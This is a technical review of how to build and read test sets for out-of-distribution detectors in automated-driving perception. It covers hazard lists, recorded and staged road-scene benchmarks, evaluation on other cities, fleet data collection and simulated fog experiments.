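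To test whether the experts' hazards made stereo matching harder, the team outlined the affected areas in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. In every combination of algorithm and dataset, the share of wrong pixels inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the share in the whole image. Boxes of the same size in random places had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas does not explain the result. The KITTI figures are less reliable, because only 37% of the pixels inside the outlines had a reference distance to compare with. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017), a follow-up with nine algorithms and five datasets, again found that the images with hazards tended to be the difficult ones.

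This is good evidence that experts can predict where hand-designed vision algorithms make mistakes. It doesn't show whether a trained network fails in the same places, or whether an OOD signal would rise there.

*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the outcome of a HAZOP analysis depends heavily on the analysts, that there is no systematic way to adapt guide words to a new field, and that the number of combinations can explode. CV-HAZOP mostly considers one deviation at a time, so it can miss difficult combinations. Its 884 combinations form 390,286 pairs, which would have taken the experts about 440 years to examine at their pace.

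### One guide word followed to a test scenario

CV-HAZOP has an entry for the location "light source", the parameter "intensity" and the guide word "more". This means the source shines more strongly than expected. As a consequence, the scene has too much light, and the hazard is that the lit objects are overexposed. The team with the hypothetical daytime pedestrian detector could turn this entry into a test.

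The team first checks whether the hazard applies. It does, because a car driving west on a clear evening has the sun in front of its camera. The team then rewrites the generic hazard for its own task as "a pedestrian disappears in the overexposed part of the image".

Next it compares the situation with the thresholds of the performance ODD. An evening street might have 5,000 lux and a visibility of several kilometres, far above both minimums, so the detector should work and the signal should stay low. Adding an upper limit for light wouldn't help, because harmless scenes at noon are much brighter. Applying the guide word has thus revealed a dimension missing from the ODD, the angle between the sun and the camera's viewing direction.

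The finished scenario could read as follows (all values are invented):

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Place | Straight street leading west, which the car enters from a shaded side street |
| Light | Clear evening, sun 5° above the horizon and within 5° of the camera's direction |
| Road users | One pedestrian dummy, crossing 25 metres ahead |
| Length | Ten seconds of video, beginning three seconds before the turn |
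| Control | Same street, hour and dummy, with the car driving east |
| Variations | Sun 15° and 30° to the side of the camera's direction |
| Domain | Borderline until the team has set a limit for the angle |
| Expected signal | Low before the turn and in the control; high on every frame in which the network misses the dummy |

The control recording has the same ambient light and visibility, so neither can explain a signal that rises only when the car drives west. If the network detects the dummy in every frame, a team that wants alarms only for wrong predictions can still use the video to test for false alarms.

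Other guide words for the same parameter lead to different scenes. "Less" gives dusk, which the team already has, and "temporal periodic" gives flickering lamps, which nobody on the team had thought of.

### Triggering conditions and standards

A low sun is an example of what ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition, a circumstance that can set off hazardous behaviour even though no component has failed. The standard covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It divides scenarios into four groups, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers are supposed to improve the design to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, and to search for unknown hazardous ones so that as few as possible remain.

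In the invented example, the analysis moved the low-sun scenario from unknown to known. If the signal then rises early enough for the car to slow down, the scenario may also become non-hazardous.

"Unknown" in this sense differs from out-of-distribution. Developers know about snow, but it is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on summer images. Conversely, a hazard that no one has noticed may be common in the training data. A test set that covers all the known triggering conditions may therefore miss inputs that are unfamiliar to the network.

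ISO 21448 also does not quantify how rare or extreme a scenario must be to count as an edge case. Rahmani and colleagues note this and doubt that one threshold could fit all vehicles, since rarity depends on the ODD and on what the system can do.

ISO 34503 lists ODD attributes. UL 4600 requires a safety case for autonomous products, a structured argument backed by evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the data used to develop it. These standards provide structure but not finished scenes, so a team still has to compile the borderline scenarios for its own OOD signal.

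### What perception engineers reported

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) asked practitioners how they specify perception systems. Between December 2021 and April 2022, they held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, including product owners, test engineers, system architects and data scientists. Each interview lasted one and a half to two hours. They coded the transcripts by theme and discussed the findings in a workshop with about 20 people, many of whom had taken part in the interviews.

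Operational design domains (ODDs) came up in every interview. The engineers wanted standards for defining them and used them to find gaps in their data, such as too few images of snow or night. They also struggled to specify how a vehicle should detect that it has left its ODD. The requirement must state what the vehicle has to recognise in its surroundings and how accurately, and both depend on the driving function. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test has the same problem, because without a stated accuracy there is no limit for acceptable missed alarms.

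Eleven of the 19 participants talked about scenarios and edge cases. Several described working backwards, starting with rough requirements and learning from tests how the vehicle should behave. This approach fits Sicking and colleagues' recommendation to compare scenarios with thresholds. But one participant wondered what it would mean to have covered children as pedestrians. An entry such as "child steps into the road" doesn't specify whether the team should count children, sizes in the image or surrounding conditions, or how much variety is enough.

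Edge cases also confuse the people who label images. In one example, annotators had to mark whether another vehicle was in the car's own lane, and didn't know what to do while the car was changing lanes. If annotators disagree about the right answer for a borderline scenario, a score against one annotator's label provides little evidence of how well the signal works. Some engineers also said they couldn't safely collect enough real data on dangerous edge cases to make their simulations realistic.

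Participants were recruited through open calls to the Swedish automotive industry and the researchers' contacts, so the sample may not represent companies elsewhere. Colleagues can also influence one another in a group interview. The study is useful for learning which tasks engineers found hard, but it didn't measure whether expert lists led to better tests.

### Definitions based on the training data

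*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) makes the more basic objection that lists of examples reflect what people find difficult and ignore what the network has learned. Breitenstein and colleagues list a major rush-hour traffic jam as a collective anomaly, yet according to Schmidt and colleagues, Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. (At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver may attend to other things.) Jams are ordinary scenes for such a system, so a signal that rose in every jam would be useless.

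The objection is correct about the jam but not about the whole list. Several of the 28 examples refer explicitly to training data. The railway crossing, for instance, is novel because none appeared in the perception algorithm's training data. But the list mixes these examples with others, such as the jam, that assume a particular training history without stating it.

Schmidt and colleagues want to replace the list with a definition. Let P be the distribution of the training data, x a new image and y its correct label. The image is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, which means that the training data contain practically nothing like it. They distinguish two kinds, which correspond to semantic and covariate shift:

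- In a semantic corner case, P(y) ≈ 0 and the part of the image that shows the new object is also improbable, but P(x) > 0 for the image as a whole. A bear on an otherwise familiar street is an example.
- In a covariate corner case, such as fog, P(x) ≈ 0 but P(y) > 0.

Under this definition, a scene stops being a corner case once the team adds enough similar scenes to the training data. This solves the problem of the traffic jam and suits OOD detection in the strict sense.

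Taken literally, however, the formulas don't work. Almost every new image differs from all training images in at least one pixel, so its probability under the recorded data alone is zero and it would count as a corner case. The semantic definition has the further problem that a whole image can't be more probable than one of its parts, so if the part with the bear has a probability near zero, the whole image does too. Schmidt and colleagues evidently mean, more loosely, that the scene looks familiar overall. To measure this, they average the network's internal features over the image and estimate the density of training images around the result.

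The choice of features then determines what counts as unusual. Schmidt and colleagues trained on Cityscapes and tested whether their density estimate could pick out images from other datasets. The AUROC was 0.998 for an Indian dataset, which they regard as a major shift, and 0.999 for A2D2, which they regard as a minor one. Because both scores are nearly perfect, they don't show which shift matters more for driving. They may also partly reflect differences between cameras, since each dataset has its own. The fog experiment, which varied only the fog, showed a clearer link between detection and the network's loss of accuracy.

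Some dangerous scenarios fall outside the definition. Schmidt and colleagues concede that overtaking a cyclist may be familiar but still risky, and that a single image can't reveal a child hidden behind a parked car. They leave scenarios that develop over time to future work. Known objects in unusual places are also ambiguous, because a fallen tree may be unfamiliar to a network that relies on location but not to one that doesn't.

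Testing an OOD signal can also be circular. Many OOD signals estimate how far an input lies from the training data. If a team used a similar estimate to label its test scenarios, a good score would mainly show that the two calculations agree. Both could fail to flag an unusual scene, such as a carnival, for the same reason.

The definitions therefore can't replace expert lists, and they can't be applied until someone has produced an image to measure. They are more useful for correcting the labels. For each scenario on the list, the team can count the training recordings that resemble it. A traffic jam with thousands of similar recordings belongs among the tests for false alarms, while a demonstration with none is a candidate for the scenarios the detector should flag.

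## Test sets of recorded and staged road scenes

Testing a detector on a listed scenario requires sensor data for that scenario. Real recordings contain sensor noise, odd reflections and other details that nobody thinks to list. In *From Big Data to Fast Data*, Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) rate real data above simulated and AI-generated data for accuracy, but below both for cost, repeatability and control over the scene. For capturing rare events, they rate real data as "limited" and the other two as "poor".

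A team can't schedule a ladder falling off a van in front of its test car, but it can place a ladder on the road, look for pictures other people have taken, or search the recordings it already has.

### Where the public sets get their scenes

Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues published Lost and Found in 2016 to test the detection of small hazards. They placed objects on roads and filmed them with a stereo camera. The dataset has 1,068 images and 42 kinds of obstacle from five streets, according to *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* by Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025). Other researchers have built new benchmarks from the same images, including a version with artificial fog. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises the dataset for including children and bicycles among its supposedly unfamiliar obstacles, because a network trained on Cityscapes has already learned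 to recognise them.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) has two tracks. The anomaly track has 100 test images from the web, and any previously unseen object counts, wherever it is in the picture, such as a camel in a field beside the road. The obstacle track has 382 test images of objects that the organisers placed on nine streets, and only obstacles on the road surface count.

*CODA* (2022) is a selection of 1,500 scenes from the driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE. Each scene contains about four unusual objects, drawn from more than 30 categories. Standard object detectors reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8%. Mean average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over categories and over stricter and looser rules for how well a box has to fit. The detectors missed most of these objects, but the recall figure doesn't show whether an OOD signal would have risen on them. Nekrasov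 and colleagues note that some of the categories, such as traffic cones, may also occur in the training data.

PeSOTIF contains images chosen for their perception hazards, which are similar to the triggering conditions in ISO 21448. As in the low-sun scenario, such a scene can be difficult even without an unknown object, and the correct detector output depends on how well the perception network performs on it.

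Nekrasov and colleagues built Spotting the Unexpected (STU), a set of lidar scans with matching camera images, from both chance encounters and staged scenes. They drove for several hours on public roads and marked the moments when objects appeared, but only two of the 70 anomaly sequences came from these drives. They staged the other 68 on quiet roads. A spotter stood at each end of the road, a third person put down objects such as a chair or a computer monitor, and a driver passed them at no more than 50 km/h. If a spotter reported an approaching vehicle, the team stopped recording and removed the object.

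This caution makes the scenes less like the situations in which an obstacle is most dangerous, for instance at motorway speed with traffic behind. Kowol (2023) explains in *Improving Neural Networks for Automated Driving using Corner Cases and Sensorfusion* that anyone who looks for critical situations on public roads puts themselves in danger, while a closed area lacks the other road users who make the situation realistic.

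An anomaly in STU is an object that could endanger the vehicle and does not occur in the training data. To meet the second condition, Nekrasov and colleagues went through the leftover categories of their training data, such as "other object", and avoided the objects they found there. They also looked at the debris categories in nuScenes. Unusual behaviour, such as a collision between two other vehicles, doesn't count as an anomaly.

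The annotators could mark doubtful points as "unlabeled", and the evaluation ignores those points. It also ignores parking meters, lamps and utility boxes, which are in the training data but belong to none of the classes the network learns. These exclusions make the scores cleaner, but they also remove the borderline objects, where an engineer would most like to know how the signal behaves.

| Set | Source of the scenes | Test data | What counts as out-of-domain |
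|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Staged, stereo camera | 1,068 images | Small obstacles on the road |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Web | 100 images | Any previously unseen object |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | Staged, camera | 382 images | Small obstacles on the road |
| CODA | Selected from three driving datasets | 1,500 scenes | Objects outside the common traffic classes |
| STU | 68 staged and two natural sequences, lidar and cameras | 8,022 scans | Dangerous objects absent from the training data |

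None of these sets shows how often obstacles occur on real roads, because their makers chose how many to include. The share of a detector's alarms that are correct can therefore be much lower on the road than in a test set. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the scans with an obstacle and 1% of the scans without one. In a test set with equal numbers of both, almost 99% of its alarms are correct. If only one scan in 10,000 on the road contains an obstacle, the same detector raises about 110 false alarms for every correct one.

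### From the launch results to 2026

Recent methods tested on SegmentMeIfYouCan use large pretrained vision models. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result so far on the obstacle track. The method takes features from DINOv3, a model trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images, and estimates how probable each feature is under the Cityscapes classes. On the anomaly images, *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an area under the precision-recall curve 6.4 points higher than that of Mask2Anomaly, an earlier method.

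With such models, "previously unseen" can't be taken literally, because DINOv3 may well have learned from pictures of the same kinds of object that the organisers found on the web. An anomaly is then an object without a Cityscapes label. Detecting such objects is still useful, but a good score doesn't show how the method would handle an object that is new to all its components.

Delić and colleagues also use a second pretrained model, SAM3, to find all areas that match the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky", and give them the lowest anomaly score in the image. In one of their examples, this removes a false alarm about a drawing on the road. In a vehicle, it would also remove a correct alarm if SAM3 mistook a fallen branch for ordinary vegetation, and it could suppress alarms about a flooded road.

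Progress on STU is easier to measure. Anomalies make up a tiny part of the data. According to *ReinSeg* (2026), 87,499 of the 193,879,969 points in the 1,960 validation scans belong to anomalies, which is on average about 45 of the 99,000 points in a scan.

For such unbalanced data, researchers prefer average precision (AP). Precision is the share of flagged points that are anomalous. As the threshold falls, the detector flags more anomalous points but usually also more ordinary ones. AP averages the precision as the threshold falls, weighting each step by the share of all anomalous points it newly flags. Random scores would give an AP of about 0.045%, the share of anomalous points in the data.

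The table compares two of the launch methods with a detector from *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) on the hidden test set. The deep ensemble combines three separately trained networks, and MaxLogit raises an alarm when a single network's highest class score is low.

| Detector | AP | FPR95 (false alarms) | Objects found | False objects per 100 real ones |
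|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (launch) | 5.17% | 58.05% | 16.75% | about 200 |
| MaxLogit (launch) | 0.95% | 81.49% | 26.14% | about 2,300 |
| Li and colleagues | 61.31% | 3.30% | 25.58% | about 38 |

The last column is calculated from the published share of objects found and the published recognition quality, TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of found, false and missed objects. For MaxLogit, whose recognition quality is 2.13%, this gives about 23 false objects for every real object.

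The newer detector has almost twelve times the AP of the best launch method because it raises fewer false alarms, but it finds no more of the objects than MaxLogit did. An object counts as found only if the prediction and the labelled object overlap across at least half of their combined area, so the detector may have flagged some of the missing three quarters but outlined them poorly. Even so, someone who read only the AP would expect far fewer missed objects.

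Most of the gain comes from artificial obstacles in the training data. Li and colleagues take ordinary scans, raise patches of the road surface into irregular bumps, and train the network to flag them. On the validation set, a network trained on the leftover objects in the training data reached an AP of 2.09%. With only the bumps as examples of anomalies, it reached 67.10%, and the complete method reached 74.24%. This is a sensible way to build an obstacle detector, but a test with objects lying on the road favours a detector trained on bumps. It gives little evidence of how the detector handles other unfamiliar input, such as the pedestrian in the giraffe costume.

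Some newer results look better still. *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher AP than the 89.00% of COVAL, the previous best method in its comparison. Both figures are for the validation set, whose anomalies anyone can download and use for tuning. Li and colleagues' detector scored 13 points higher on that set than on the hidden test set, so results from the two sets shouldn't appear in the same ranking. ReinSeg's developers selected their model using only ordinary scans and kept the validation anomalies for the evaluation.

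A low FPR95 can also be misleading when there are so many ordinary points. Li and colleagues report 1.43% on the validation set. If they scored roughly the same points as ReinSeg's developers, their detector wrongly flags about 1,400 points per scan and correctly flags 42.

A ranking of methods on one test set may not hold on another. MaxLogit had beaten deep ensembles on camera images, but Nekrasov and colleagues found the reverse for average precision (AP) on their lidar scans. They suspect that individual lidar networks are too confident about anomalous objects and that disagreement between several networks partly corrects for this.

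### Another city as a borderline test

The sets described so far contain conspicuous objects, and earlier tests often used even less borderline examples. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020), Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues used road users cropped from KITTI and nuScenes images as in-domain data and test photographs from ImageNet, a general image collection, as out-of-domain data. They acknowledge that some of the ImageNet photographs may show cars. Such a test also cannot establish whether the detector reacts to the object or to the different style of photograph.

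A network trained on images from some German cities will eventually be used in another city or with another camera. The classes stay the same, and the streets look similar but not identical. Nobody can tell from the images alone whether the network will perform well on them, so recordings from other cities or cameras are a natural borderline set.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested out-of-distribution detection with three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes: PSPNet, DeepLab v3+ with the large feature extractor ResNet101, and DeepLab v3+ with the smaller MobileNet v2. They looked for datasets with comparable classes and image sizes whose images they could locate by city or GPS position. The six evaluation sets they formed came from four datasets and included 500 Cityscapes images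 from cities that the networks had not seen in training.

Their OOD signal is a class-conditional Mahalanobis distance. For every pixel, the network outputs a vector o with one value for each of the 19 classes. Henriksson and colleagues collected up to a million correctly classified training pixels per class and calculated their mean vector μ and covariance matrix S, which describes how the 19 values vary together. If the network assigns a new pixel to class c, its score is

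d = √((o − μ_c) S_c⁻¹ (o − μ_c)ᵀ).

The distance is small if the output deviates from the mean in a way that is common for that class. If the network gives a pixel 60% for "person" and 40% for "rider", the distance may be moderate, because networks often split the probability between these two classes. If the 40% goes to "sky" instead, the distance should be much larger, although "person" still has 60%.

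The vehicle then accepts only pixels whose distance is below a threshold. This creates a trade-off between risk and accepted share, which is the number of accepted pixels divided by the number of labelled pixels. The risk is 1 − IoU on the accepted pixels. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of correctly assigned pixels of a class, divided by all pixels that belong to the class, that the network assigns to it, or both. If a class has 100 pixels and the network finds 92 of them but wrongly adds eight others, the IoU is 92/108 and the risk is 14.8%. The risk therefore differs from the share of accepted pixels that are wrong.

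Lowering the threshold reduces the accepted share, but it should also reduce the risk, because misclassified pixels should have the largest distances. Henriksson and colleagues count a whole evaluation set as in-distribution if some threshold gives a risk of at most 15% and an accepted share of at least 50%. The table gives the accepted share at the 15% limit.

| Evaluation set | Images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet |
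|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 500 | 99.19% (pass) | 98.18% (pass) | 98.67% (pass) |
| KITTI training, Karlsruhe | 49,004 | 94.59% (pass) | 62.22% (pass) | 98.31% (pass) |
| KITTI validation, Karlsruhe | 12,276 | 86.19% (pass) | 46.36% | 93.48% (pass) |
| BDD100K, USA | 3,281 | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 362 | 0.16% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 41,277 | 0.27% | 0.01% | 42.66% |

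None of the three networks was trained on the KITTI training set, since "training" is only the name of that part of the dataset. Both KITTI sets come from Karlsruhe, yet DeepLab with MobileNet passes on the training set and fails on the validation set, which is in-distribution for the other two networks. DeepLab with ResNet fails only narrowly on A2D2, where it would need a risk limit of 15.24% to keep half of its pixels. It fails much more clearly on the BDD100K sets, where it would need a limit of 28.59%.

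The two limits are hypothetical, and small changes to them would relabel the near misses. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) proposes the trade-off as a way for safety engineers to set requirements for a network. This seems more useful than AUROC alone because it shows how much of the output remains after the rejections. But the accepted share does not show which pixels were kept. A system that rejected every pedestrian and kept the road, buildings and sky would have a high accepted share.

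Whether a set passes also depends on the OOD signal. A perfect signal would reject only the wrong pixels, so any set would pass if the network got at least half of its pixels right. A failed set may therefore mean that the network can't handle the images, that the signal doesn't separate right pixels from wrong ones, or both. On the Israeli images, the AUROC for DeepLab with MobileNet was 0.54, hardly better than guessing. On several sets, a stricter threshold even raised PSPNet's risk, because the signal rejected right pixels before wrong ones. Using this rule to label sets for testing the same signal would therefore be circular.

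The results are also a best case. Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds for each image, spread between the smallest and largest distance in that image, and averaged the results at each step. They acknowledge that a vehicle couldn't do this while driving. A single fixed threshold could give worse results.

When networks trained on German streets fail on American ones, the look of the streets may not be the cause, because place, camera and labels all change together. Some BDD100K cameras point in another direction, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does. The networks did best on KITTI, which comes from a city near those in Cityscapes and follows the Cityscapes labelling conventions. Henriksson and colleagues call the comparison unfair because of these differences. Recorded sets can show that performance drops, but finding the cause requires changing place, camera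 or labels one at a time.

Labels based on unfamiliarity alone would have been different. Schmidt and colleagues' density estimate, described above, separated A2D2 from Cityscapes almost perfectly, although one of the three networks here came close to passing on A2D2. When a signal is meant to detect wrong predictions, the label for a new city therefore applies to only one version of the network, and the team has to check it again after every retraining.

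### When the detector chooses its own test

A manufacturer with many cars on the road could collect borderline scenes automatically by having each car upload a scene whenever its OOD signal is high. This is a reasonable way to find new training data, but it produces a misleading test set.

Suppose the fleet meets 100 scenes in a month in which the network overlooks someone. The signal is high in 80 of them, which the cars upload, and low in the other 20. Engineers label the 80 scenes, and a test on them finds no missed alarms. The signal's true missed-alarm rate is 20%, but the 20 scenes that would show this are no longer available. Collecting for another year would enlarge the test set but still leave out the scenes where the signal is low.

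Networks do make these confident mistakes. In Nekrasov and colleagues' launch tests, the lidar network classified a chair on the road as a vehicle with high certainty, so a car that uploaded only uncertain scenes would not have saved this one. In Li and colleagues' example, a network without their method classified an armchair as part of the road surface.

Using a new version of the detector doesn't solve the problem by itself. If it resembles the old one, it will probably be confident in many of the same scenes. A different detector is at an unfair disadvantage, because the test set contains scenes that the old one was sure to flag but lacks the scenes where the new one might do better.

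The remedy is to save scenes for reasons that have nothing to do with the signal. Reis and colleagues distinguish several kinds of trigger, some of which can serve this purpose:

- A rule-based trigger applies a limit to raw measurements, as an event data recorder does when it detects an accident. Hard braking would be another candidate.
- An error-based trigger responds when expected and observed behaviour differ. In shadow mode, for instance, new software runs in the background without controlling the car, and the system saves the scene if the driver does something else.
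- A semantic trigger searches for content that people can name, such as "a person in a costume". Models that compare images with text can do this without a special detector for each phrase.

Anomaly-based triggers, which compare a scene with earlier data, need particular care because they are independent only if they use different evidence from the signal under test. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that this is possible within one sensor. Their system has one branch that looks for objects outside the known classes and another that tries to reconstruct normal scenes and flags what it can't reconstruct. Each branch found anomalies that the other missed. But because the two share part of the same network, they may also miss some of the same anomalies.

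People can also act as triggers. Kowol built a driving simulator in which two human drivers judge critical situations by eye while a network processes the scene. Their judgement doesn't depend on the network's uncertainty. However, the simulator's images are artificial and its movements are less natural.

Every independent trigger misses some scenes. A driver who doesn't notice a pedestrian won't brake, and a text search finds only what someone thought to search for. It therefore makes sense to add a random sample, for example one short clip per thousand kilometres, chosen before anyone knows what it contains. Most of these clips will be dull and labelling them takes time, but only they let the team estimate how often the signal stays low when the network is wrong.

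### Collecting what is still missing

An independent trigger can still fill a disk with recordings of the same scene. Reis and colleagues point out that most anomaly detectors compare new scenes with a fixed model of what is normal, which changes only after engineers retrain and reinstall the software. Until then, a car whose detector flags roadworks as unusual will record the same roadworks every time it passes them.

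They propose a closed loop in which every decision depends on what the collection already contains. At step k, the car summarises the new scene as a feature vector z[k]. It also keeps a compact description of the collection so far, θ̂[k−1], and a target, θ*. It then estimates the value of the scene as

ψ[k] = V(θ̂[k−1], θ*, z[k]),

which is high if the scene would bring the collection closer to the target. A rule turns this value into a decision to keep or discard the scene, and the car updates its description of the collection before the next decision.

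For the hypothetical daytime pedestrian detector, the target might be 500 clips each from dry days, rainy days, dry dusk and rainy dusk. If the collection already has 500, 480, 210 and 12 of these, respectively, another rainy-dusk clip is highly valuable, while another dry-day clip adds nothing toward the target. The OOD signal is not used to choose clips, so scenes that it misclassifies with high confidence are as likely to be selected as others from the same group.

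The car can still discard an unusual scene if z lacks the dimensions that make it unusual. If z covers only light and rain, the car discards the carnival procession because z doesn't distinguish it from other clips recorded on dry days. Features from the perception network's own layers could represent costumes, but the network would then again influence which scenes it is tested on. Computing the features with a separate model and adding a random sample of clips would reduce this problem.

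A collection balanced across conditions does not reflect how common each condition is. If the car records each clip's probability of being kept, engineers can later reweight the clips to recover the original proportions. This works only for scenes that had some chance of being kept, so the car should occasionally keep a clip even from a condition that already has enough.

Reis and colleagues' paper is conceptual. They refer to their own 2025 implementation but leave testing the complete approach in real driving to future work. They describe the loop mainly as a way to collect training data. To use the collected scenes as a test set, a manufacturer would have to keep them out of the next round of training, although the network could learn most from the rarest ones.

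## Controlled experiments that move a scene across the boundary

A controlled experiment can separate causes that a comparison between cities mixes together. A team changes one property of a scene and keeps the rest fixed. The property might be fog density, lighting, a pedestrian's distance, how much of the pedestrian is hidden by a parked van, or the type of object on the road, and it usually comes from the semantic dimensions in the specification. The team changes it in steps, from well inside the domain to well outside it, and records the share of scenes in which the OOD signal fires at each step. A plot of these shares against the property gives a firing curve.

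### Reading a firing curve

Suppose the team with the daytime pedestrian detector renders 200 simulated streets, each with one pedestrian, at seven levels of visibility. The performance ODD ends at 250 metres of visibility and the uncertainty ODD at 60 metres. The team compares three signals, each at its supplier's recommended threshold, and counts how often the network misses the pedestrian. The detector and all the numbers are invented.

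| Visibility (m) | Network misses the pedestrian | Signal A fires | Signal B fires | Signal C fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| 500 | 1% | 1% | 35% | 11% |
| 300 | 2% | 2% | 88% | 13% |
| 200 | 10% | 4% | 97% | 12% |
| 150 | 35% | 9% | 99% | 14% |
| 100 | 70% | 60% | 100% | 13% |
| 60 | 95% | 97% | 100% | 12% |

Signal A fires late. At 150 metres, the network misses the pedestrian in 35% of the streets but A fires in only 9%, so at least 26% of the streets are missed alarms. Signal B fires early. At 300 metres, still inside the performance ODD, it fires in 88% of the streets although the network fails in only 2%, so at least 86% of the streets are false alarms if the team wants alarms for wrong predictions. Signal C fires in about one street in eight, however thick the fog is.

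Moving the threshold could correct A or B, but not C if its scores don't depend on the fog. If the test had used only 1,000 and 60 metres, A and B would have looked equally good.

The curve also has to be read together with the results for each street, because it doesn't show whether A fires in the same streets where the network fails. At 100 metres the network fails in 70% of the streets and A fires in 60%, so A could miss failures in anywhere from 10% to 40% of the streets. With 200 streets, sampling error also makes a rate of 9% uncertain by about four percentage points in either direction.

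Some properties don't fit this scheme neatly. Object types have no natural order, so their results are plotted as bars instead of a curve. Changing a pedestrian's distance also changes her size in the image and the part of the street behind her.

### Weather and light in steps

Writing hundreds of matched scenes by hand would be tedious, so a team can generate them with the programming language described in *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020). A short program can specify a car 20 to 40 metres ahead, up to 10 metres to either side and roughly in line with the road, and a simulator then renders as many scenes as the team wants. Replacing a range with a single value fixes that part of the scene while the rest varies. Fremont and colleagues recommend this for finding out why a network failed on a particular image.

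The language was tried on a network that detects cars, using images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The network's precision, the share of its detections that were really cars, was 83.1% on the test set for generic conditions, 85.7% for good conditions and 72.8% for bad conditions. The test measured the car detector rather than an OOD signal, so the results only suggest where such a signal should rise.

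*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu et al., 2022) provides a much larger set of simulated weather, produced with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It has 4,250 sequences with constant conditions and 600 in which the conditions change during the drive, for example from clear to foggy and back. A segmentation network trained only on clear daytime scenes reached a mean IoU of 83.6% on such scenes, 62.4% in fog, 54.6% in rain and 42.8% at night.

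They also measured the expected calibration error of several uncertainty estimates and repeated this with real images from BDD100K. The table gives the error for two of them, a deep ensemble and the entropy of one network's class probabilities, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes.

| Data and estimate | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, entropy | 3.3% | 48.8% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
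| SHIFT, ensemble | 1.4% | 23.4% | 8.9% | 36.9% |
| BDD100K, entropy | 9.6% | 9.7% | 7.7% | 48.6% |
| BDD100K, ensemble | 12.6% | 11.7% | 11.8% | 39.8% |

Findings from the simulator carry over to real roads at night but mostly not in fog and rain, although Sun and colleagues conclude that they do carry over. The entropy's calibration collapses in simulated rain, while in real rain it is slightly better than on a clear day. The methods rank the same in the simulator and on real roads only on average over all the shifted conditions, where less than one percentage point separates them on the real images. In real fog and rain, the entropy even has a lower error than the ensemble. Simulated rain may have been heavier than the rain in BDD100K, whose weather tags are coarse. Whatever the reason, a firing curve from the simulator could misplace the point at which the alarm fires on real roads.

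The changing sequences would suit a test of whether a signal switches on and off near a boundary and whether it falls again once the fog clears. Sun and colleagues instead used them to study networks that adapt to new conditions during driving.

Two studies from 2025 come closer to a firing curve. One is *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis written with Volvo Cars. Chen and Wang added two kinds of noise to CARLA images and also took images from other simulated towns. The further an image's internal features were from those of the training images, the worse the object detector performed. The thesis includes no test on real roads.

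Schmidt and colleagues added three levels of artificial fog to Cityscapes. They used the density estimate described earlier as their signal and compared it with the mean IoU of U3HS and Prior2Former (P2F), two segmentation networks designed to flag unknown objects. The fog density β is the rate at which fog weakens light per metre. The distances in the table come from the usual convention that visibility is about 3/β.

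| Fog density β | Visibility | AUROC of the signal | Mean IoU, P2F | Mean IoU, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 0.678 | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 0.872 | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 0.985 | 68.5% | 51.9% |

The signal detects fog better as the fog degrades perception more, which is the desired behaviour. Schmidt and colleagues report correlations above 0.9 in absolute value, but with only three points, almost any two quantities that both change steadily would correlate that strongly.

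Their FPR95 values fall from 84% to 45% and then 7%. If the familiar images are the positive class, as in the image-classification benchmark they extended, these values are the rates of missed alarms. The signal would then fire on about 16%, 55% and 93% of the foggy images, giving three points on a firing curve, with false alarms on 5% of the clear images.

The alternative of averaging the uncertainty that U3HS assigns to each pixel did far worse. In the densest comparison of places, Cityscapes against Indian streets, the AUROC was 0.095, so the Indian images usually had the *lower* uncertainty. A firing curve can therefore slope the wrong way, and a vehicle relying on such a signal would take too little care in unfamiliar scenes.

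Schmidt and colleagues also simulated sensor faults, with 50 levels of noise and 20 sizes of white box covering 0.7% to 11.9% of the image. The signal detected stronger faults better. They left out smaller boxes because the signal didn't detect them reliably. A test of late firing should include those smaller boxes and count how many pedestrians the network misses behind them.

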